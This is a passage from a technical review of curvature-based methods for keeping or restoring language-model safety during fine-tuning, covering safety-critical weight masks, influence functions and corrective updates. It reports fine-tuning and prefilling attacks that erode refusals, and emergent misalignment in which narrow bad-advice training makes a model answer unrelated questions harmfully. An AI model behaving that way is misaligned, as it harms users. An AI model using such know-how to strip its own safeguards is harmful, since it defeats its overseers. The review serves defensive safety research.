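Several of these scores come from pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting weights. Deleting weight $i$ changes it by $-\theta_i$, so the first-order term of the Taylor expansion predicts a change in loss of $-\theta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the weight's gradient. A score called SNIP takes the size of this term on each example and averages:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,|\theta_i\, g_i(x)|\,\right].$$

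This score is first-order, so it doesn't measure curvature. Taking absolute values before averaging stops opposite gradients from cancelling; gradients of 1 and −1 from two examples average to zero, but their absolute values average to 1.

The squared gradient, $\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]$, is the Fisher diagonal again, so this score does use curvature. It can rank weights very differently from SNIP. Suppose one weight has value 0.01 and gradient 1, and another has value 1 and gradient 0.1. SNIP ranks the second weight higher (0.1 versus 0.01), while the squared gradient ranks the first higher (1 versus 0.01). Fine-tuning usually moves weights a little instead of setting them to zero, so the squared gradient is the more relevant score.

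Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, use the squared gradient to protect general knowledge while a model unlearns hazardous biology. Their method trains ten feed-forward layers but freezes the 1% of weights in those layers with the highest Fisher values on the data to be retained. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed within three points of its original MMLU score. Sadhu et al. describe this freezing mask as an approximation to a null-space projection. The approximation would be exact only if the weights did not interact.

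The third score does include interactions. It comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from the early 1990s, which deletes one weight and adjusts the others to limit the damage. It minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta$ subject to $\Delta_i = -\theta_i$. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives

$$\Delta = -\frac{\theta_i}{[H^{-1}]_{ii}}\,H^{-1}e_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\theta_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}},$$

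where $e_i$ is 1 for weight $i$ and 0 for all others. The first expression is the best adjustment, and the second is the damage that remains. For the earlier pair of weights with curvature 1 each and an off-diagonal entry of 0.99, deleting a weight of value 1 costs 0.5 if the other weight stays put. If the other weight rises by 0.99 to compensate, the cost falls to about 0.01. The diagonal would rate both weights as important, while the inverse Hessian shows that either can stand in for the other.

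Another common score, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the overall size of its input. The product measures how much the layer's output would change if the weight were set to zero. Wanda needs no gradients, but like AlphaEdit, it doesn't account for whether a change in the layer's output affects the model's answer.

### Expected Safety Impact

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, replace the loss with a direct measure of safety. They define $S(\theta)$ as the average probability, according to a separate judge model, that the model's response to a harmful prompt is safe. The Expected Safety Impact of a weight is

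$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|,$$

where the standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$ stands for how far the weight is likely to move. Sampling words one at a time blocks the gradient, so they replace each sampled token with a weighted mixture of tokens that the judge can process and differentiate.

ESI is a first-order score. It averages the gradient over prompts before taking the absolute value, so a weight that makes some answers safer and others less safe can score close to zero. Qi and colleagues compute $\sigma$ from a single saved model, which has only one value for each weight, so $\sigma$ presumably measures the spread of weights across a whole matrix or layer. If so, $\sigma$ affects how weights in different matrices rank against each other, but the ranking within each matrix depends only on the gradient.

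Their first method, Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET), trains the top 1% of weights for 100 steps on harmful prompts paired with safe responses. The table gives attack success rates after training on one of their two safety datasets. The first rate is for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the second is for WildJailbreak, which disguises such requests. SN-Tune picks whole neurons by how much removing each one changes the model's internal activity. SafeLoRA projects a LoRA update towards the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned base.

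| Method | Llama-3-8B: HarmBench | Llama-3-8B: WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5-7B: HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.2 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.2 |
| Random 1% of weights | 32.7 | 55.1 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| LoRA | 18.4 | 38.6 | 31.8 | 49.6 |
| SN-Tune, 1% of weights | 17.0 | 36.9 | 29.7 | 47.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 13.6 | 30.9 | 25.4 | 43.1 |
| SET, 1% of weights | 5.2 | 14.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |
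| Full fine-tuning | 4.0 | 12.9 | 6.0 | 18.7 |

SET came within two points of full fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. A separate test of different mask sizes gives 9.1% for Llama-3-8B on HarmBench instead of 5.2%, so the paper's figures are not entirely consistent. With either figure, SET did far better than training a random 1% of weights, so the choice of weights mattered for learning to refuse.

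SET's effect on the alignment tax is less clear. Qi and colleagues report that SET left maths, knowledge and coding scores almost unchanged, while full fine-tuning lowered them. But they did not measure these abilities after training a random 1% of the weights, and SET does not use general data when scoring weights. The model may have kept its abilities only because 99% of its weights stayed the same.

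The second method, Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), protects safety during later training. The general idea is to freeze the most safety-critical weights, but the experiments froze all but the 10% with the lowest scores. After training on school maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 78.0%, and its HarmBench attack success rate rose from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% gave similar accuracy (77.8%) but an attack success rate of 26.1%. A neuron-based method, RSN-Tune, gave 77.5% and 24.6%. All three learned the task about equally well, so SPA's advantage can't come from learning less.

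Across three models and three tasks, SPA raised attack success by 0.1 to 1.1 points on HarmBench and 1.7 to 2.0 points on WildJailbreak. One task was sorting news articles into four topics, and training on such a task can make safety scores misleading. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that models trained to give one-character answers sometimes answered harmful questions the same way, and that an automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Qi and colleagues counted only full compliance as a successful attack, so such replies would more likely have counted as safe. Their medical question-answering task, which requires full sentences, gave nearly the same result, so misleading scores probably don't explain SPA's success.

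None of this evidence shows whether curvature would help. Qi and colleagues compared ESI with SNIP, Wanda, gradient size and a neuron score by perturbing the weights that each ranked highest. Perturbing ESI's choices affected safety most, but the comparison did not include the Fisher diagonal or any score based on the inverse Hessian.

### IRR and the repairs that followed it

Some methods apply a mask after fine-tuning. IRR (Identify, Remove, Recalibrate), introduced in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024), starts with a model that has lost some of its safety while learning a new task. It flags a weight change as unsafe if its sign conflicts with that of a safety update and the weight has a high value on the Fisher diagonal. It then resets those weights:

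$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1 - m)\odot\delta ,$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the original safety-aligned model, $\delta$ the change from fine-tuning, and $m$ is 1 for each unsafe change.

Resetting weights can worsen performance on the new task, so IRR adjusts the remaining changes with the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula. In the two-weight example, if fine-tuning raised both weights and the mask reset one, the formula would raise the other further to keep the task loss low. This adjustment doesn't account for safety, so it could restore some of the harm that the mask removed.

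*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weight changes that are most useful for the task while limiting the total estimated loss of safety. It then adds a correction to recover the safety that is still missing, whereas IRR's correction is for the task. NLSR replaces only the neurons that differ significantly from those of a reference model with strengthened safety. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), NLSR restored safety better than SafeLoRA with no significant loss of task accuracy.

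More recent methods for restoring safety after fine-tuning rely less on choosing individual weights. *TRACE* (2026) describes merging the weights of different models as a dominant approach. *LSSF* (2026) adds back a low-rank safety component, which changes many weights in a coordinated way.

### Whether safety and capability use separate weights

A mask works best if some weights matter for safety and little else. Pruning research from 2024 offers partial evidence that such weights exist. It found that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights, but those weights may be hard to identify, and the model may also need them for other things.

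*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su et al., 2026) tested whether different safety datasets pick out the same weights. It measured overlap across ten datasets by dividing the number of weights that all ten selected by the number that at least one selected. The overlap was 28% to 46% with SNIP, depending on the model and mask size, and 55% to 72% with Wanda. With NLSR, which selects weights within LoRA matrices, it was about 40% on two models and only 1% on Mistral 7B.

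These figures are far above chance, because ten random selections of 1% would have almost nothing in common. Each dataset used for SNIP and Wanda contained only 128 examples, so sampling noise probably accounts for some of the disagreement. The more damaging result is that removing weights that also ranked highly on general data reduced the overlap to 15–26% for SNIP and 25–37% for Wanda. The overlap can fall in this way only if the weights that every safety dataset selects are more likely than the other selected weights to be ones that general ability also depends on.

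Redundancy may be another reason for the disagreement. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a mask to find a small set of feed-forward neurons that can produce refusals on its own. In three base models, these sets contained less than 1% of the weights. But there seems to be no single set of safety weights, since separate searches of the same model found sets that could each produce refusals independently but shared only 26% of their components.

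This matters less for training than for protection, because a developer who wants to add safety needs only one set of weights that can learn it. When Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to one such set, average attack success was 2.3 points lower than with ordinary supervised training and 6.5 points lower than with ordinary preference training. The models kept 99.58% of their original capability on average. Restricting training to random sets of the same size gave worse results.

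Freezing a set of weights is a weaker safeguard, because the frozen weights still receive inputs from weights that can change, and later layers can override their output. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing preserved safety during later training, and one, by Wei and colleagues (2024), in which it did not stop fine-tuning attacks. SPA's results are consistent with both findings because SPA froze 90% of the weights, not just a small safety set.

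### What a mask cannot express

Even with perfect scores, a mask can only decide whether each weight may move. In the two-weight example, raising one weight and lowering the other is nearly free, while raising both is costly. Freezing one weight forces the other to move alone, which costs 0.5 for a step of 1. Leaving both free also allows the costly change. The projection that allows only the safe combination is

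$$P = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{while a mask has the form } \begin{pmatrix} m_1 & 0 \\ 0 & m_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries make the two weights move together, and a mask has none.

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for preserving safety. Their method, WSR-Tune, collects a layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals and finds the eigenvectors $U$ of their covariance. It rewrites the weight matrix as $\tilde W = WU$, so each new coefficient controls how one output responds to a whole pattern of inputs. It then freezes the coefficients with the largest gradient magnitudes on the safety data.

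Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on another task and averaged the attack success rate over four kinds of attack. With nothing frozen, the average was 53.8%. Freezing the top 10%, 30% and 50% of ordinary weights reduced it to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, while freezing only 10% of the rotated coefficients reduced it to 14.7%. They also report a better overall trade-off between safety and task performance. The rotation uses the layer's inputs but not its output gradients, so in K-FAC terms it uses $A$ without $S$. *SafeAnchor* (2026) instead takes its directions from the empirical Fisher of the LoRA weights, keeping enough eigenvectors to cover 90% of the total.

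Choosing directions in weight space instead of individual weights doesn't guarantee that safety and capability can be separated. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed five models. Later updates along those directions had unusually strong effects, improving maths ability when the training data was maths problems and increasing harmfulness when the data was harmful. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, removing those directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and maths ability. The directions came from past weight changes, so the result does not rule out a better separation based on curvature.

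*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), by contrast, reports that safety training with LoRA had little effect on general performance, even though LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers. The paper attributes the small effect to safety updates that lie largely outside the directions the original model relies on most.

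## Influence functions and repairs that use inverse curvature

Influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian to estimate how training examples affect a model. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses the same inverse to estimate the effect of deleting weights. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. In alignment work they can help find the training examples behind an unwanted behaviour, or compute a weight change that corrects it.

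### Deriving the influence function

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, begin with weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $J$ over $N$ training examples. Giving example $m$, with loss $\ell_m$, some extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\ell_m(\theta).$$

The gradient of the new objective must be zero at the new minimum, whatever the value of $\epsilon$:

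$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla \ell_m(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$, and writing $g_m$ for the example's gradient, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \frac{1}{N}\,g_m = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}g_m .$$

Removing the example means setting $\epsilon = -1$, which moves the weights by about $\tfrac{1}{N}H^{-1}g_m$. A measurement $f$, such as the probability of refusing a certain request, then changes by about $\tfrac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top H^{-1} g_m$.

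For a simple average, the estimate is close to the true answer. Suppose the model is one number fitted to ten values by least squares, so its optimum is their mean, 5. The curvature is 1. If one value is 14, its gradient is $5 - 14 = -9$, and the formula predicts that removing it moves the mean to 4.1, while the actual new mean is 4.

Neural networks rarely meet the formula's assumptions that the weights are at a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian is invertible, so researchers replace the Hessian with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this changes what the formula estimates. The result is closer to the proximal Bregman response function, which *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) describes as the model's response to an upweighted example when its predictions and weights are kept close to their current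 values. An influence score therefore estimates a local change rather than the result of retraining from scratch.

### Why inversion makes small errors costly

Multiplying by the inverse curvature divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, so a gradient of (1, 1) becomes a movement of (0.01, 1) when the curvatures are 100 and 1. The directions with the lowest curvature, which are the hardest to measure, therefore contribute most to the movement.

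Influence functions depend mainly on accurate estimates of low curvature, because they multiply the gradient by the inverse of the curvature. EWC multiplies by the curvature itself, so it depends mainly on accurate estimates of high curvature. Suppose a direction has a true curvature of 0.01 and an estimated curvature of 0.001. For a step of 1, EWC's penalty (with $\lambda = 1$) would be 0.0005 instead of 0.005, which hardly matters, but the inverse would multiply the gradient by 1,000 instead of 100. The same absolute error in a curvature of 100 would change the inverse by less than 0.01%.

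Ignoring the flat directions can make influence estimates less accurate. Wang and colleagues, whose method speeds up the computation of inverse products, tested this on small image classifiers. They kept only the directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001, and compared the resulting influence estimates with actual retraining. The estimates were much less accurate when they kept only the sharp directions. Accuracy continued to rise as the solver worked out the flatter directions, long after the sharp ones had settled. Damping and early stopping make the inverse more stable, but they can also remove useful information.

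### Finding the examples behind a collateral effect

Emergent misalignment is a collateral effect in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to investigate which examples caused it. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions ten times each and had another model judge the answers.

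After training on bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the training data barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a harmful-text classifier, did not significantly change the rate.

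The ranking was also informative between its extremes. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths and trained on one tenth at a time, misalignment ranged from about 20 points below to 20 points above the level produced by training on a random tenth. Part of this difference may come from how well the model learned the bad advice itself, since training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad answers within the training topic from about 95% to just under 80%.

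These scores came from a model that was already misaligned, because the method needs examples of the bad behaviour to compute $\nabla f$. A developer would have to fine-tune once, measure the damage, filter the data and fine-tune again. Scores from another model usually worked less well. For career and education advice, rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, compared with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between two runs of the same model.

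It isn't clear how much the inverse curvature contributed, because EK-FAC did only slightly better than comparing gradients without any curvature correction. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found something similar with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets that were half harmless and half misaligned. Their method replaces $\nabla f$ with the gradient of an internal direction associated with a trait such as "evil", and it filtered out harmful data better than ordinary influence functions. But a much simpler score, which only measures how strongly each example activates that direction, was competitive in many settings and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

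*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses EK-FAC to find examples that promote toxic language and penalises them during training instead of filtering them out.

### Computing a corrective update

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues use inverse curvature to repair a model that has become less safe while learning another task. They aim to raise the loss on harmful content, $L_{\text{forget}}$, while letting the loss on the new task, $L_{\text{retain}}$, rise by no more than 0.1. The paper's 2025 preprint gives the method and results in detail.

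Under the quadratic approximation, and ignoring the task gradient, this becomes

$$\max_\Delta \; \nabla L_{\text{forget}}^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta^\top H_{\text{retain}}\,\Delta \le \delta^2 .$$

At the solution, the harmful gradient must be proportional to $H_{\text{retain}}\Delta$, so

$$\Delta \propto H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}} .$$

Multiplying the gradient of the harmful loss by the inverse of the task loss's curvature gives an update with the same form as the estimate for removing training examples, with the harmful examples as the ones to remove. If the task loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 along two parameters and the harmful gradient is (1, 1), the update is (0.01, 1). It raises the harmful loss by 1.01, to first order, and the task loss by about 0.5. A plain gradient step with the same effect on the harmful loss would raise the task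 loss by about 12.9.

The procedure in the preprint is as follows:

1. Take the fine-tuned model and allow changes only to its LoRA weights.
2. Estimate the inverse curvature with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. It takes small trial steps and records how the gradient changes after each one. Bach and colleagues store about ten such pairs, using batches of 64 examples from the task data and from a set of harmful prompts.
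3. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss on 50 other harmful prompts.
4. Multiply this gradient by the inverse curvature, scale the result to a fixed length and add it to the LoRA weights. Also shrink the LoRA weights slightly towards zero.
5. Repeat from step 2, for three rounds in total.

On one H100 graphics processor, each round takes about seven minutes for the curvature estimate and less than 20 seconds for the update.

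Ten pairs of steps and gradient changes give a very rough picture of the curvature. The LoRA weights for Llama-2 7B number about 16.8 million, but L-BFGS can use these pairs to distinguish at most 20 directions from the rest. In all other directions, the update follows the gradient. The method also scales each step and each gradient change to length one before storing them, which discards information about how sharp the loss is. For a step along a single eigenvector, the stored pair would imply a curvature of 1 whether the true value was 100 or 0.01.

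The preprint's main formula raises the harmful loss, but the algorithm in its appendix has a minus sign that would lower it. The algorithm would make sense if the harmful prompts were paired with refusals as the correct answers. Otherwise, one of the signs must be wrong.

### Results for safety and task performance

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses. They measured harmful responses to 382 prompts from AdvBench using an automated judge and human review. The table gives results for two of the models. SaLoRA is a competing method that adds a fixed safety module during fine-tuning.

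| Model and method | Harmful responses (%) | Dolly loss | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, original | 1.4 | 1.9 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, LoRA | 25.5 | 1.2 | 72.4 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, SaLoRA | 8.1 | 1.2 | 75.7 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, restoration | 3.0 | 1.3 | 76.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.0 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 24.7 | 1.2 | 60.2 | 44.5 |
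| Qwen2.5 7B, SaLoRA | 3.4 | 1.2 | 69.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, restoration | 1.5 | 1.4 | 75.1 | 53.3 |

Restoration brought harmful responses close to their original level and kept most of the improvement on Dolly. On Llama-2 7B, it eliminated harmful responses, as did SaLoRA and SafeLoRA. The repair was less complete under a prefilling attack, which supplies the first few words of a compliant answer. Under this attack, Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 63.0% of prompts after restoration, compared with 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.4% for the original model.

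The improvement may come mainly from shrinking the LoRA weights towards zero rather than from curvature. These weights represent the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original, so shrinking them partly undoes the fine-tuning. The results fit this explanation, since GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores also moved back towards those of the original models and the Dolly loss rose slightly. A useful control would shrink the LoRA weights, without using curvature or harmful prompts, until the Dolly loss matched that of the restored model. None of the competing methods in the table does this.

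The 3.0% here is also hard to compare with results from other papers. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeTune* that researchers typically test a repair on their own damaged model, with their own judge and choice of baselines.

### Whether safety was moved or erased

Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning does not erase safety but shifts it to less influential parts of the weight space. Their main evidence is that the loss on harmful content has nearly the same shape before and after fine-tuning. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, they changed the weights in two directions derived from gradients and measured the loss at 400 points on a grid, using 32 examples. They then estimated the curvature at each point and compared the two models:

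$$\text{structural difference} = \left(1 - \left|\operatorname{corr}(\nabla^2 L_{\text{before}},\, \nabla^2 L_{\text{after}})\right|\right) \times 100\% .$$

The difference was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. With LoRA, which their repair uses, the differences were 12.79% and 71.98%. The landscape for harmful content still changed less, but it was not nearly as well preserved as the 1.46% figure suggests.

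The measure can also miss large changes. A correlation ignores scale, so the difference would be 0% if every curvature became ten times larger. The formula also takes the absolute value, so the difference would be 0% if every curvature changed sign. The grid covers only two of billions of directions, so it cannot show where in the weights a behaviour is located.

The preprint's other evidence is that the losses on individual harmful prompts hardly changed order. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the losses before and after fine-tuning was 0.994, even though the share of harmful responses rose from zero to 24.7%. After the repair, the correlation with the original model's losses was 0.996 and the share of harmful responses was 1.5%. The correlation was almost the same for the safe and unsafe models, so it is a poor measure of whether safety survived. One possible reason is that some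 harmful prompts are much harder to predict than others, which would keep the losses in nearly the same order even if the model stopped refusing.

The success of a short repair is somewhat better evidence that something remained. *Safety at One Shot* reports full recovery from a single safety example, which also suggests this. But a model might also recover quickly because refusing is easy to learn. Applying the same repair to a similar model that had never received safety training would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does that, the landscape plots are compatible with safety having moved but don't show that it did.

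### How accurate influence estimates are

Hong and colleagues measured how much each approximation to the Hessian affects influence scores. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the training data. This was feasible because the networks were tiny and the dataset contained only 1,797 images of handwritten digits. They then calculated the linear datamodelling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of training on each half.

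More accurate curvature generally gave better influence scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by a version without cross-layer terms, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table breaks down the total drop in score quality from the exact Hessian to K-FAC by step, for a network with eight layers of 16 units. A negative share means the step slightly improved the scores.

| Approximation step | Curvature error, 10 epochs | Lost influence accuracy, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Lost influence accuracy, 1,000 epochs |
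|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Dropping cross-layer terms | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Using EK-FAC within layers | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

The largest curvature errors did not always reduce accuracy the most. Early in training, the Gauss-Newton approximation accounted for 3.5% of the curvature error but 72% of the lost accuracy. After long training, most of the lost accuracy came from dropping cross-layer terms and from K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. These proportions may differ in language models, since the experiment included no transformers. Hong and colleagues also discarded all eigenvalues with magnitudes below 0.0001, which could hide errors in the flattest directions.

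Wang and colleagues tested their EK-FAC-guided solver on models ranging from small classifiers to GPT-2, which they fine-tuned 1,000 times on Wikipedia text to measure the true effects. Their scores correlated with retraining results at around 0.5 in many settings, and often at about 0.6 when they averaged estimates from several models. For a convolutional image network, the correlation was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with the improved inverse and averaging. These estimates still leave much of the variation unexplained. Some of the remaining error probably comes from assumptions that a better inverse cannot fix, such as the assumption that every training run reaches the same minimum.

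Adding up individual scores creates another problem when a developer wants to select a group of examples. Two near-duplicates may each have a high score, although using both has little more effect than using one. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* corrects for this by including the curvature of the measurement, $H_f$. If $u_S$ is the sum of $H^{-1}g_i$ over a group $S$, the estimated effect of adding the group is

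$$-\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S .$$

The second term reduces the estimated benefit when examples push the model in similar directions. In one test, standard influence scores did worse than random selection at choosing instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B. The corrected scores beat earlier influence and similarity methods on five of seven tasks.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences showing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, the sentences were probably responsible. The researchers then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

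For the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten were direct matches for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the best result was only 30%, although a simple keyword search found matching sentences every time. For facts, no method exceeded 35%. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and comparing gradients without curvature was consistently the weakest method. Inverse curvature therefore seems to have helped more here than in the tests on emergent misalignment.

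The scores may be right even if few of the high-scoring sentences are direct matches. Many of the others had related grammar, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study of 15 grammatical patterns in which removing such indirectly related influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The results for facts give less support to the scores. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten results mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, and 19% mentioned both.

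## How well curvature estimates predict damage

Penalties, projections and masks all depend on an estimate of how much a weight change would harm the behaviour measured on the reference set. That estimate can be judged by how closely it resembles the true curvature matrix, how well it ranks possible updates by harm, or how accurately it predicts the amount of harm. A projection needs only the correct ranking, but a developer who wants to set a tolerance before training also needs the amount.

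### Agreement with the true matrix

Comparing an estimate with the full Fisher matrix is practical only for very small networks. For a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, computed the full matrix $F$ and its normalised overlap with simpler matrices. For the diagonal $D$, this is

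$$\frac{\langle D, F\rangle}{\lVert D\rVert\,\lVert F\rVert},$$

where $\langle D, F\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two matrices are identical up to scale. It was about 0.09 for the diagonal and 0.01 for the identity matrix, which treats all weights as equally important.

$D$ is $F$ with its off-diagonal entries set to zero, so $\langle D, F\rangle$ equals $\lVert D\rVert^2$ and the overlap reduces to $\lVert D\rVert / \lVert F\rVert$. An overlap of 0.09 therefore means that the diagonal accounts for only $0.09^2$, or 0.8%, of the sum of $F$'s squared entries. A group of about 120 equally sharp, perfectly correlated weights would give the same overlap.

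EWC with the diagonal still caused less forgetting than plain training, and a penalty with the full matrix caused even less. De Haan and colleagues started all the runs from the same weights and adjusted them to reach 90% accuracy on the new task after the same number of steps, so the differences in forgetting did not come from learning the new task less well.

Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, prove how much the diagonal can hide about a whole layer. For a curvature matrix over $d$ weights with no negative eigenvalues, the largest curvature $\lambda_{\max}$ satisfies

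$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\text{mean of the diagonal}} \le d .$$

The proof uses the equality between the sum of the diagonal entries and the sum of the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is at least the average eigenvalue, and it is at most the sum because no eigenvalue is negative.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights, each with a curvature of 1. If the weights do not interact, the largest curvature in any direction is also 1. It is about 500 if every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 0.5, and 1,000 if every off-diagonal entry is 1. EWC would apply the same penalty in all three cases because it uses only the diagonal entries, but a step of length 1 in the sharpest direction would raise the loss by 0.5, about 250 or 500, respectively.

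Measurements on real networks are less alarming. In two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the layer with the highest average curvature also had the highest peak curvature. Average curvature understated the differences between layers by a factor of several, but ranked the layers in roughly the same order as peak curvature. Actual updates also lay mostly outside the sharpest directions. For three image classifiers learning a second task, Moser and colleagues calculated the quadratic estimate of the loss increase if each layer had moved entirely along its sharpest direction. On average, it was about 800 to 2,500 times the estimate for the actual update.

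### Ranking updates by harm

*MIXSD* (2026) tests ranking on larger language models. It trains Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on invented facts, invented arithmetic operations or real trivia, using several training methods. It measures forgetting as the average drop in score on five tests of maths, coding and general knowledge. The curvature estimate is an empirical Fisher diagonal computed from 979 examples of the same five tests. This favours the estimate because the reference set closely matches the abilities being tested.

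The paper compares the distance the weights moved with a ratio that ignores distance and depends only on direction:

$$R = \frac{\Delta^\top \hat F \Delta \,/\, \lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat F)/d} .$$

The numerator is the estimated curvature along the update, and the denominator is the average curvature over all $d$ weights. The ratio is near 1 for a random direction and above 1 for an update concentrated in weights with high Fisher values. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with forgetting.

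| Model | Checkpoints | Squared distance moved | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The ratio accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in forgetting at 4B and about a third at the other sizes. Distance accounts for almost none of the variation in the two larger models. This is good evidence that the Fisher diagonal contains useful information about direction.

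The correlations probably overstate how well the ratio would rank updates from a single training method. Many checkpoints come from the same training runs, so they aren't independent. Ordinary fine-tuning also tended to have both high ratios and severe forgetting. At the final checkpoints, it had the highest ratio in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and it caused the most forgetting in eight of the nine. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and the other methods.

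There are also clear exceptions. One method trains the model on its own answers, guided by a copy that can see the correct ones. When the 1.7B model learned invented facts this way, its ratio was only 0.49, but its average score fell by 51.5 points. In the 8B model's arithmetic runs, the update with the highest ratio (1.39) lowered the score by 5.6 points, while ordinary fine-tuning, with a ratio of 1.25, lowered it by 18.7.

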